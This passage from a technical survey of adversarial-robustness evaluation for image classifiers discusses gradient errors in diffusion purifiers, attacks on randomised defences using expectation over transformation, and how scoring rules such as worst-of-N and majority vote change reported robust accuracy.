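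- Missing guidance gradients. Guided purifiers such as GDMP compare the image with the original input at every step and steer it accordingly. The input therefore affects the answer along a second route, which basic checkpointing ignores. In GDMP the resulting error was many times larger than the correct gradient.

They also found a bug in the code for DiffHammer, an attack designed for purifiers. The code ran the defence forwards in short steps, but then computed gradients for longer steps using images saved from the short-step run.

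Kassis and colleagues obtained 48.05% for DiffPure by correcting only the gradients, as they still scored a single purification. An earlier evaluation led by Yiming Liu, which also used checkpointing, reported 62.11%, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled because the two studies used different test images and attack settings. The corrected attack also did not beat every approximation. Kassis and colleagues list 48.28% for the surrogate method and 46.88% for DiffAttack, another attack built for purifiers, though their own attack took only 10 steps and some earlier ones took up to 100.

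They also rebuilt existing attacks with corrected gradients, which allows a closer comparison. An image counts as lost if any of ten purifications leads to an error. Under this rule, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 33.79% against the original DiffAttack and 15.63% against the rebuilt version. Against DiffHammer, it fell from 22.66% to 10.16%. Each attack's design stayed the same, so most of these differences probably come from the gradients.

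### Purifiers that follow a gradient of their own

Some purifiers clean an image by moving it downhill on a function $U$ that is low for natural-looking images. One step has the form

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\,\nabla U(x_k)+\text{noise}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The Jacobian of this step is $I-\eta\,\nabla^2U(x_k)$, so an exact attack needs second derivatives of $U$. Standard software treats the inner gradient $\nabla U$ as a constant unless the programmer asks for more. The second term then vanishes and leaves the identity matrix. An evaluator who believes the attack is exact is in fact running BPDA with the identity, which does poorly against purifiers.

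Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn in *TARO* that this mistake can severely inflate the measured robustness of purifiers that optimise the image at test time, and they keep the second derivatives when they attack their own defence.

MimicDiffusion is a guided purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker without the guidance gradients has no meaningful gradient to follow. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. After restoring the missing gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% when any error among the 128 counted as a failure.

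Both figures combine the effects of a gradient fix and a change of scoring, because the original result used a different scoring rule. If single purifications fail 7.33% of the time on average, at most 14.7% of images can fail on half or more of their purifications. Majority voting alone could therefore not have brought accuracy much below 85%, so most of the fall to 25.78% must come from the stronger attack. The 2.73% is much weaker evidence about the gradient, because if every image had the same 7.33% chance of failing on each purification, almost none would survive 128 purifications, even under the original attack. Scoring the corrected attack with the original rule would have isolated the effect of the gradient fix.

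Even correct code can produce an uninformative gradient. Du and colleagues studied a purifier in which $U$ is a neural network with LeakyReLU units, which are piecewise linear. The second derivative of such a network is zero almost everywhere, so the purifier's exact Jacobian is the identity, and an attack that uses the exact gradient is no better than BPDA. They also trained a similar network with smooth units. This version had 49.80% accuracy under BPDA and 6.08% under the attack with the exact gradient.

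Du and colleagues compare the 6.08% with the 54.90% that the defence's designers reported, but the designers' network used LeakyReLU units, and for that network Du and colleagues report about 53.5%. The 6.08% is for a retrained model. It gives good reason to suspect the original, and an evaluator could follow this up by testing the original on adversarial examples made with the smooth version.

### Rounding errors in the cross-entropy loss

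The purifier is not the only place where a gradient can go wrong. In the ballot classifiers, rounding in the cross-entropy loss was enough to stop PGD, and the same loss can mislead an attack without producing an exact zero. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y)$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, $p_i$ the corresponding probability and $y$ the correct class. When the model is very confident, the computer may round some of these tiny probabilities to zero and lose precision in others.

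*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by rescaling the scores before computing the loss. It multiplies every score by $t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest scores. This makes the gap $t$ however confident the model was, and the predicted label stays the same. For the ballot image with scores of 49.2 and −48.6, setting $t=1$ raises the probability of the wrong class from about $3\times10^{-43}$ to 27%.

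The code must treat $\Delta$ as a fixed number when it differentiates. Otherwise, a two-class model would have a rescaled gap of $t$ for every input, so the loss would be constant and its gradient would be zero again.

An earlier version of the method always used $t=1$. Yu and colleagues recompute $t$ at every step to minimize the worst-case rounding error. For two classes and an attack that has not yet succeeded, the best $t$ solves $t=1+e^{-t}$, which gives about 1.28. This is close to 1, which explains why the refinement made little difference in their tests.

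On most of the CIFAR-10 models attacked under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the new loss lowered robust accuracy by roughly 1 to 3 points more than cross-entropy did. One large model's accuracy fell from 67.96% to 65.95% with 100 steps, close to the 65.87% that AutoAttack reached with at least 4,900. The accuracy of a defence called neural level sets fell much further, from 79.12% to 40.12%. A simple score-difference loss lowered it to 40.07%, so an evaluator can catch a case like this without the rescaling.

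Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller rounding errors, but rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class has in the sum, which may explain part of the improvement. Repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects, since it reduces rounding errors without changing the weights.

### Checking the gradient numerically

A wrong gradient rarely causes an error message, so the evaluator has to check it before trusting the attack. Kassis and colleagues confirmed that every image recomputed in the backward pass exactly matched the one from the forward pass. Du and colleagues compared checkpointed gradients with directly computed ones and found that they agreed to within about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. This comparison works only if the full direct calculation fits in memory, so the evaluator may need to shorten the chain.

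Matching the images catches mismatched time steps and noise, but it can miss a forgotten guidance route or second derivative, because neither changes the images. A numerical check catches both, since it alters the input itself and measures what happens to the loss by every route:

1. Fix all the defence's random numbers, and choose a random direction $v$ of length 1.
2. Run the full defence forwards at $x+\eta v$ and $x-\eta v$, with $\eta$ small.
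3. Compare the measured slope with the one the gradient predicts:

$$\frac{\ell(x+\eta v)-\ell(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\approx v\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)$$

4. Repeat for several directions, images and values of $\eta$. If $\eta$ is too large, the curvature of the loss distorts the result, and if it is too small, rounding does.

For the chain that squares 3 twice, $\eta=0.01$ gives $(3.01^4-2.99^4)/0.02\approx108.001$, which agrees with the computed 108. If the code had used 8 instead of 9 as the saved intermediate value, it would have returned 96, and the mismatch with 108.001 would have exposed the error. The check needs only forward runs, so memory is not a problem even for a long chain.

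A gradient that passes the check is correct but may not be useful. In the rounding example, the measured and computed slopes are both zero, so the gradient passes but gives the attack no direction. BPDA's slope of 2 fails the check, as it should, because BPDA is not meant to reproduce the true slope. For BPDA and surrogate gradients, the evaluator should instead take increasingly large steps in the suggested direction, up to the full allowed change, and see whether the real defence's loss rises. Small steps are not enough, since in the rounding example a step of 0.02 has no effect and a step of 0.08 flips the label.

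## Attacking a defence that uses randomness

The numerical gradient check works because the evaluator fixes the defence's random numbers. In normal use, a stochastic defence draws new ones each time it handles an input. An attacker preparing an image doesn't know which numbers the defence will draw, and so needs a change that works for as many draws as possible.

### Averaging over the draws

Let $\theta$ stand for all the random choices in one run, such as the angle of a rotation or the noise a purifier adds, and let $L(x,\theta)$ be the loss on input $x$ under those choices. The gradient from one run is exact for that run's choices, but a step that follows it may lower the loss in the next run. The attacker therefore tries to raise the average loss over all possible choices.

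If there are $K$ possible draws with probabilities $p_k$, then

$$\nabla_x\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,L(x,\theta_k)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\nabla_x L(x,\theta_k)$$

because the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes. The same holds for a continuous range of draws if the loss is smooth enough:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[L(x,\theta)]=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\nabla_x L(x,\theta)]\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x,\theta_j)$$

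In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker runs the defence $m$ times on the current image at each PGD step, averages the $m$ gradients and moves in the resulting direction.

Suppose the slope for one pixel follows a bell curve with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, and a single sample has the right sign about 54% of the time. Averaging $m$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt m$, so the sign is right about 67% of the time with 20 samples, 87% with 128, and 95% with about 270.

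The derivation assumes that the input doesn't affect the probability of each draw. Stochastic activation pruning violates this, because it drops neurons with probabilities that depend on their values. The exact gradient then has an extra term that EOT omits, although EOT still defeated that defence.

The loss must also have no jumps. If a defence adds noise and then rounds the result, the slope is zero for every draw, so the average slope is also zero, even though the average loss changes smoothly with the input. The attacker then needs BPDA as well as EOT.

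Some defences average the model's scores over many runs and return the top class. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines such a classifier as $F(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(T(x))]$, where $T$ is the random processing and $f$ gives the scores. $F$ is deterministic even though $T$ is random. An attack should average the scores before computing the loss, and the evaluator should estimate $F$ from enough runs before counting the attack as a success. Earlier evaluations typically used 10 to 30 samples, so an attack may have changed the estimated top class but not the true one.

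### Dividing the budget between steps and samples

An attack with $k$ steps and $m$ samples per step computes $k\times m$ gradients. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues used this product to compare attacks fairly. They reran five published attacks that had relied on EOT, but with one sample per step.

| Defence | With EOT (steps × samples) | Success | One sample per step | Success |
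|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 steps | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 steps | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 steps | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 steps | 98.4% |
| Statistical detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 steps | 96.1% |

(k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic. The attack adds noise to smooth out its jumps.)

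These defences had too little randomness to stop an ordinary attack, because an attack that takes many small steps already averages over the randomness. In the pixel example, suppose the attacker takes 20 steps, each a twentieth of the original size and based on one sample. The pixel ends up on the right side of its starting point about 64% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to the 67% for one full-size step based on 20 samples. This works only if the gradient barely changes over the 20 steps.

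Step size matters when comparing attacks with and without EOT. Gao and colleagues found that attacks without EOT did best with small steps, while attacks with EOT needed larger ones. An evaluator who changes the number of samples should therefore tune the step size again.

EOT starts to help when a defence is more random. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. Two targeted attacks on ImageNet each computed 1,000 gradients against this defence, with a noise level of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The attack that used 100 steps with 10 samples per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the attack that used 1,000 steps with one sample per step.

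Gao and colleagues recommend starting with the ordinary attack, since its success shows how little it takes to break the defence. Its failure says much less. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attacked DiffPure with 20 steps and measured 69.04% accuracy with one sample per step and 55.96% with ten. (The 62.11% that Kassis and colleagues quote from this study belongs to a version of DiffPure retrained on adversarial noise, so it should not serve as the baseline for the ordinary one.)

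To show that an attack has converged, an evaluator can double the number of steps and the number of samples separately, as Li and colleagues did with DiffPure. Liu and colleagues increased both at once, from 20 steps and 10 samples to 200 steps and 20 samples. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 48.93%, and the accuracy of a similar purifier on ImageNet fell from 46.92% to 35.31%. The smaller setting was clearly too weak, but the comparison doesn't show whether it had too few steps, too few samples or both, or whether the larger setting was enough. The ImageNet run took about seven days on eight graphics processors for 1,024 images, so many evaluators will have to check convergence on a subset of the images.

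The number of samples at which an attack converges on one defence may be too few for another. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), varied the number of samples in their attack on several purifiers. Against a purifier based on likelihood maximisation, going from 5 samples to 10 lowered accuracy by 7.48 percentage points, and going from 10 to 20 lowered it by only 0.51. Against DiffPure, the same changes lowered accuracy by 1.44 and 1.41 points, so it had not begun to level off.

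### What more randomness costs

If a little randomness fails to stop an attack, designers can add more, but the model then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. They usually compensate by retraining it on randomly processed images. This makes the model more invariant, meaning that its answer depends less on the random draw. Gao and colleagues argue that this invariance also removes the protection that randomness provided.

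They prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign, the attacker can shift the input by 1, and the defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. They define robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column, derived from their formulas, gives the share of all inputs that stay correct.

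| Version | Accuracy without an attack | Share of correct answers that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random noise | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random noise, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random noise, retrained classifier, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

By their measure, the noise raises robustness from 59.4% to 70.4%, and retraining and voting lower it again, but robust accuracy stays at 50%. At this attack budget, the apparent gain comes entirely from excluding the inputs that the noise made the classifier get wrong before any attack.

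Experiments on real images show a similar trade-off. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 models with Gaussian noise of 0.25. Before retraining, the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time, but the model was only 14.7% accurate without an attack, and guessing would give 10%. Retraining raised accuracy to 77.9% and attack success to 29.5%. A model that gives nearly random answers is hard to steer towards a chosen class, so evaluators should report accuracy without an attack alongside attack success.

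Tramèr and colleagues drew a related lesson from the defences they broke: randomness rarely helps unless the design gives a principled reason for it.

### Freezing the randomness

When an attack on a random defence fails, the fault may lie in the gradient, the loss or the number of samples. The evaluator can separate these by removing the randomness and then restoring it gradually:

1. Set the same random seed before every run, both during the attack and when scoring it. Submit one image twice and confirm that the scores match exactly.
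2. Attack the frozen defence with ordinary PGD. If this fails, check the gradient and the loss before adding any samples.
3. Let the defence alternate between two known noise patterns, then three, five, ten and so on. Average the gradient over all of them at each step.
4. Restore fresh draws, and increase the number of samples until the result levels off. Score the attack on draws it has not used.

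Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure in this way, with versions that cycled through 1 to 100 noise patterns. Robust accuracy against AutoAttack's version of PGD was 67% with one pattern, 83% with two and 88% with three, which matched the original random defence. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, since the deterministic, one-pattern version kept 67 of the 88 percentage points.

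Later results undermine that conclusion. Other studies measured DiffPure's accuracy without an attack at roughly 89% to 93%, so this attack barely affected the random version. Stronger attacks have since reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to below 50%. The 67% is an upper bound too, because it was measured with the same weak attack. The ratio of the two numbers therefore can't show how much of DiffPure's true robustness comes from denoising.

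The rise from 67% to 88% is more informative. An attacker who knows the three patterns can compute the exact average gradient, so having too few samples need not be a problem. Either few changes fool the classifier under all three patterns, or the attack failed to find them. A stronger attack on the three-pattern version could help show which is true.

The frozen version may still have been partly random. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but the standard version also adds noise at every denoising step. Submitting the same image twice would reveal any randomness left after fixing the seed.

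For two other defences, freezing the randomness made little difference. With around five or more noisy copies per answer, randomised smoothing had about the same robust accuracy whether the noise was fixed or fresh. An energy-based purifier also gave nearly identical results either way. This suggests that their measured robustness did not depend on the randomness being unpredictable, though a stronger attack might reveal a difference. Fixing the seed invalidates randomised smoothing's mathematical guarantee, so the frozen version is useful for testing but cannot replace the original where that guarantee matters.

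A deterministic version also makes brute-force checks possible. Lucas and colleagues chose between one and six random directions around an image and tested a grid of points along them. With six directions and nine values for each, the grid had at most 531,441 points. They then ran PGD restricted to the same directions. On an undefended model, PGD with 20 restarts found adversarial examples for every image that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On k-Winners-Take-All with six directions, it found them for only 83% of such images, while the grid found them for all. Such a gap is a sign of gradient masking. The test would be hard to interpret on a random defence, where the same point can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

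Lucas and colleagues therefore advise designers of random defences to release a deterministic version for evaluation.

### Attackers who know the draws

In a frozen test, the attacker knows which noise the defence will use. Liu and colleagues extended this to a defence that still draws fresh noise for each image, by giving the attacker the exact draws that the defence will use when it scores the finished image. They tested a purifier with DiffPure's design but a smaller network. The ordinary attack used 20 steps and 10 samples.

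| What the attacker knows, besides the model | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the draws | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Knowing only the initial noise hardly helped the attacker, because the later noise still changed the outcome. A second purifier, which adds noise only at the start, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

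This threat model is usually unfair to the defence, which may legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret. Liu and colleagues call it realistic if the attacker knows the seed or starting state of the random number generator. That could happen if, for example, a deployed system uses a fixed seed from its published code. Without such a leak, 16.80% is not the purifier's robust accuracy against a white-box attacker.

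This estimate is for a more knowledgeable attacker and a smaller purifier than the earlier DiffPure estimates used, so it doesn't correct them. It can look like the latest correction because Liu and Wei (2025) list it after them in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

The test is more useful as a diagnostic. It shows how well the purifier removes an adversarial change when the attacker can target a known random draw. The rest of the measured robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the draw. Liu and Wei split robustness in the same way and treat this second part as gradient masking that EOT cannot remove, whereas Liu and colleagues consider it a real benefit of randomness.

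Suppose a defence tosses a coin for each image. One change fools it on heads, a different change fools it on tails, and no single change works for both. An attacker who knows the toss always succeeds, but one who doesn't can succeed at most half the time. That 50% is real robustness for a single attempt. It would be masking only if some change worked for both and the attack had missed it. The known-draw test gives the same result in either case, because it allows a different change for each draw.

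Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 known sets of noise and averaged the gradient over all of them. The resulting change to the input raised the loss much less than one aimed at a single known set. They infer that no single direction works well for every draw of the noise. But the attack took only one step, so a longer search might have found a more effective change.

### When the average gradient misleads

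EOT estimates the gradient of the average loss, but increasing the average can conflict with the attacker's goal of causing errors on as many draws as possible. Suppose a defence has two equally likely draws, and the attacker shifts the input by $r$. An error occurs when the loss is positive. The loss is $1-(r-2)^2$ for one draw and $1-(r+2)^2$ for the other, so the average is $-3-r^2$. This is highest at $r=0$, where both losses are −3 and neither draw produces an error. At $r=2$ the average is only −7, but the first loss is 1, so the defence fails on half of all runs. An attack that exactly follows the average gradient ends at $r=0$ and finds no errors, which makes the defence look perfectly robust.

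Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups of draws whose most damaging changes are far enough apart. They argue that diffusion purifiers often behave this way: many draws share a weakness that one change can exploit, while the rest pull the attack in other directions. Their attack, DiffHammer, tries to follow only the first group. At each step it has three stages:

1. Purify the image ten times, and estimate which of the purified copies a single further change could fool together.
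2. Give those copies more weight when averaging the gradients at the purified images.
3. Pass the weighted average back through one representative purification, which saves nine expensive backward passes.

On CIFAR-10, they found that under PGD with EOT, the model still correctly classified 52.73% of the copies purified by DiffPure and 49.41% of those purified by the guided purifier GDMP. Under DiffHammer, the shares were 42.54% and 41.64%. They acknowledge they do not fully understand why the gradients conflict.

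Kassis and colleagues reply that the original comparison used faulty gradients. They also argue that the draws do not fall into fixed groups, because an attack with correct gradients can steer the purification itself. They reran both attacks with corrected checkpointed gradients on 256 images and classified ten purified copies of each.

| Defence | Scoring rule | Accuracy under plain attack | Accuracy under DiffHammer |
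|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Majority vote | 39.45% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Majority vote | 16.80% | 25.39% |
| DiffPure | Any error counts | 17.19% | 10.16% |
| GDMP | Any error counts | 7.03% | 7.81% |

Under majority vote, DiffHammer did better than the plain attack on DiffPure by 3 images in 256, which could easily be chance. On GDMP it did worse by 22 images. These results are good evidence against replacing the plain attack with DiffHammer.

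They do not rule out conflicting gradients. When a single error counts as a successful attack, DiffHammer beat the plain attack on DiffPure by 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to random variation, but 18 images is a large gap to dismiss without repeated runs. There is also reason to expect a gap, because an attack that concentrates on a small group of vulnerable draws can cause one error without causing errors on most draws. The theoretical reply does not settle the question either, because the two-draw example misleads an attack with exact gradients.

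Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that the purifier's gradient matters more than the choice of draws. Leaving that gradient out of DiffHammer raised DiffPure's accuracy by 27.44 points, while the difference between DiffHammer and PGD was 10 points.

The sensible default is therefore the plain attack with EOT and a gradient the evaluator has checked. If this attack fails on an image, the evaluator can attack several frozen draws one at a time, then test each resulting image on fresh draws. In the two-draw example, this would lead to $r=2$ or $r=-2$ and expose the errors that averaging missed.

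## Scoring a defence whose answers vary from run to run

Because a stochastic defence can give different answers for the same image, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. With purifiers, the choice of rule affects a large share of images. Liu and Wei found that a diffusion model's internal noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as an attack-sized change to the input did. Wang and colleagues ran attacked images through DiffPure ten times each, and 46.3% of them caused errors on some runs but not on others.

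### Four scores and the systems they describe

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the defence classifies attacked image $i$ correctly on a fresh run. Four scores are in common use:

- **Single run.** The evaluator runs each image once and counts the correct answers. This describes an attacker who has one try at a system that answers after one run.
- **Average over runs.** The evaluator runs each image many times and averages the share of correct answers. The expected result is the mean of $p_i$, the same as for a single run, but it varies less from one evaluation to the next.
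- **Worst-of-N.** An image counts as robust only if all $N$ runs are correct, which has probability $p_i^N$. This describes an attacker who can submit the same image $N$ times and needs one success, for example to log in or to get a message past a spam filter.
- **Majority vote.** The system itself runs $K$ times and returns the most common answer. This score applies only if the deployed system really votes.

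An image that the defence classifies correctly 95% of the time survives ten tries with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. For a majority vote with two possible answers and an odd $K$, the probability of a correct result is

$$\sum_{k>K/2}\binom{K}{k}p^k(1-p)^{K-k}$$

With 11 runs, an image at 60% wins the vote with probability 0.75, and an image at 40% wins with probability 0.25. Voting therefore helps images that are right more than half the time and hurts the rest. (With ten classes, an image at 40% can still win if the wrong answers are spread over several classes.)

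Two defences with the same average accuracy can score very differently under the other rules. For example, one might always classify the same 60% of attacked images correctly and always get the rest wrong, while the other classifies each attacked image correctly on 60% of runs.

| Score | First defence | Second defence |
|---|---|---|
| Single run (expected) | 60% | 60% |
| Average over runs | 60% | 60% |
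| Worst-of-10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Majority of 11 | 60% | 75% |

Kassis and colleagues object to the average because a few fragile images can dominate it and because it mixes the failures of individual runs with the robustness of images. The table supports the second objection, but the average is still the right quantity to report when the attacker has only one try.

Voting takes more computing time. On one A100 processor, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 image, 6.5 seconds for ten copies and 26.5 seconds for 128. Voting also protects well against resubmission when the defence usually classifies the image correctly. An image classified correctly in 95% of runs survives ten single-run tries only 60% of the time, but it would survive ten votes of 11 runs each more than 99.9% of the time. An image classified correctly in 60% of runs would survive ten such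 votes only about 6% of the time.

### Repeated submission

Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness itself creates a weakness, because an attacker can keep submitting the same input until the defence makes a mistake. The attacker needs only the final label, not gradients or scores. They call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

Their comparison is with the frozen, fixed-seed version of the same defence, against which trying again achieves nothing. Let $q_x$ be 1 if the frozen version's answer to input $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise. If the designer draws the seed at random, and the attacker has not fitted the input to that seed, then $q_x$ equals 1 with probability $p_x$. Averaging over inputs and seeds gives

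$$\mathbb{E}[p_x^N]\le\mathbb{E}[p_x]=\mathbb{E}[q_x]$$

On average, then, the random defence does no better than its fixed-seed version, and it does worse if any input has a $p_x$ strictly between 0 and 1 and the attacker has more than one try. Lucas and colleagues make the stronger claim that $p_x^N\le q_x$ for each input, which is not always true. If $p_x=0.9$, the fixed seed has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer, in which case $q_x$ is zero regardless of the number of tries. The random version still has a 35% chance of answering correctly on all ten tries for that input.

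They tested the argument on randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. As the number of tries grew, the random version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's, even with 100 copies per vote. The images had no adversarial changes, so the whole decline came from repeated tries.

The argument holds only if the attacker does not know the seed and submits an identical input each time, which limits its use as advice to designers. An attacker who knows the random draws can do far more damage, so a leaked fixed seed could be more harmful than repeated submission. An attacker who alters the image slightly between tries may get a different answer even from the fixed-seed version.

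### One attack on DiffPure, scored two ways

Under the plain exact-gradient attack that Kassis and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy by worst-of-10 was less than half its robust accuracy by majority vote. They also varied the number of purified copies per test:

| Defence | Copies per test | Worst-of-N | Majority vote | Majority vote, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 89.06% |
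| DiffPure | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 91.02% |
| DiffPure | 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 92.19% |
| GDMP | 1 | 8.59% | 8.59% | 91.80% |
| GDMP | 10 | 7.03% | 16.80% | 92.19% |
| GDMP | 128 | 5.47% | 32.81% | 92.19% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that worst-of-N robustness consistently falls as the number of copies grows, but for DiffPure it rose by one image between 10 and 128 copies. The attack in the 128-copy runs also averaged its gradient over 128 samples instead of 10, so the table does not isolate the effect of scoring. The one-copy rows need particular caution because their figures, 35.16% and 8.59%, also appear in the paper as results for a different protocol, which runs the finished image 20 times.

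The scoring rule can also change how strong an attack looks. When attacked using BPDA instead of exact gradients, DiffPure kept 72.27% accuracy under majority vote but only 32.81% under worst-of-10. An evaluator who reported only the worst-of-10 figure might think that BPDA had nearly broken the defence. Exact gradients lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points more than BPDA did under majority vote, and by 16 points more under worst-of-10.

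### The selection effect

Du and colleagues argue that worst-case scoring can overstate an attack's strength. Many attacks test the image at every step and stop at the first wrong answer. That answer may be due to chance, and the defence may classify the same image correctly on nearly every later run. In an example they plot, the loss was much lower and less stable at the first wrong answer than later in the attack.

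If a single error counts as a success, an attack that does nothing can appear to work. Suppose the defence classifies an unaltered image correctly 99% of the time. The probability that it is correct on every run is 0.90 for ten runs, but $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, for 1,000 runs. An attack with 100 steps and ten copies per step runs the defence 1,000 times, so the defence would almost certainly misclassify the image at least once even if the attack's changes had no effect.

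A label such as "worst-of-10" can therefore hide very different numbers of tests:

| Protocol | When it tests | Runs per test | Most runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional single run | Finished image | 1 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Finished image | 20, any error counts | 20 |
| Du and colleagues | Saved image | 50, scores averaged | 50 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Each of 100 steps | 10, any error counts | About 1,000 |
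| Wang and colleagues | Each of 150 steps | 10, any error counts | About 1,500 |

Testing only the finished image gives a higher score. Kassis and colleagues measured 35.16% on a DiffPure classifier using the protocol of Liu and colleagues, which tests only the finished image, and 17.19% on the same classifier when they tested at every step. Part of that difference may come from the attack, which ran for 20 steps instead of 100 under Liu and colleagues' protocol.

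Wang and colleagues give two reasons for testing inside the attack. It requires no extra runs, because the attack already needs them to compute its next gradient, and each test uses random draws that the attack has not yet seen. Fresh draws prevent the attack from fitting the image to the draws that score it, but the result is still selected, because the algorithm returns the lowest robustness found at any step.

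This affects averages and majority votes as well as the worst case. If the defence classifies an image correctly on 90% of runs at every step, there is about an 85% chance that its lowest ten-run average over 150 steps will be 60% or less. If it classifies an image correctly on 80% of runs, it has only a 0.6% chance of losing a given ten-run vote by giving six or more wrong answers, but a 47% chance of losing at least one vote over 100 steps.

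Kassis and colleagues reply that many filters for spam, phishing and child abuse material keep no record of past attempts, so an attacker can retry as often as they like. Against such a filter, a count over 1,000 runs can be fair, but only if the claim allows the attacker 1,000 submissions. It is unfair for a login system that locks the account after ten attempts, which is why Wang and colleagues say they chose ten. Runs on the attacker's own copy of the defence do not count as submissions, because the deployed system will draw new random numbers.

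When submissions are unlimited, worst-of-N is no longer meaningful, since any image with $p_i<1$ is eventually misclassified. The expected number of tries needed to get the first error, $1/(1-p_i)$, is more useful. It is 100 for an image classified correctly 99% of the time and 2 for one classified correctly 50% of the time. That difference would matter to an attacker even if a table counts both images the same way.

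### Rescoring saved images

Du and colleagues separate the attack from the scoring. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the attack and save one adversarial image per input. They save the last image from ordinary PGD, or the one with the highest loss from AutoAttack's version.
2. Run the full defence on each saved image many times with fresh draws.
3. Average the model's scores over those runs and take the top class.

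The second and third steps need no gradients. For an energy-based purifier they took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation, so an evaluator can do many more runs.

They applied this to DiffAttack. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, had reported that it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues generated adversarial images with DiffAttack's code, saved them and rescored them:

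| Attack on DiffPure | One run | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack | 45.69% | 42.75% |

Going from one run to 50 raised the measured accuracy under DiffAttack and lowered it under the other attack, as expected if most of DiffAttack's borderline images were classified correctly more than half the time and most of the other attack's were not. It also widened the gap between the attacks from 9.8 percentage points to 18.8. Du and colleagues emphasise the larger gap, but the 50-run figures describe a system that averages its scores over 50 runs. DiffPure as originally proposed answers after a single run, so the 9.8-point gap is the relevant comparison for it.

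The rise from 46.88% to 55.49% is weaker evidence of a selection effect than it looks. The two studies used different test images, and Kassis and colleagues say the original DiffAttack result came from purifying the finished image once, which would leave little room for selection. Kang and colleagues were also aware of the problem. They treat each classification as a coin toss with an unknown bias, point out that one error does not show that an image usually fools the defence, and have their attack keep working on images that the defence has already misclassified.

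The two positions are compatible once each has its own question. Worst-of-N measures the risk from an attacker with a stated number of submissions, and rescoring measures how reliably a finished image fools the defence. Neither can replace the other, but an evaluator can calculate both from the same fresh runs. If an image was right on $k$ of $R$ runs, an unbiased estimate of its chance of surviving $N$ tries is

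$$\binom{k}{N}\Big/\binom{R}{N}$$

An image classified correctly on 48 of 50 runs has an estimated 64% chance of surviving ten tries. The formula requires $R$ to be at least $N$. Wang and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer runs, and that the usual substitute tends to overstate robustness. For instance, if an image is classified correctly on 80% of runs, estimating from a single run gives an average of 80% for its chance of surviving ten tries, but the true chance is 11%.

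### An unattacked control

To find out how much of a low score comes from repetition, the evaluator can put the original images through the same test. Wang and colleagues come closest to doing this. They ran unattacked CIFAR-10 images ten times each, and the results are a useful baseline for DiffHammer:

| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Average over runs | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.98% | 76.56% |
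| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

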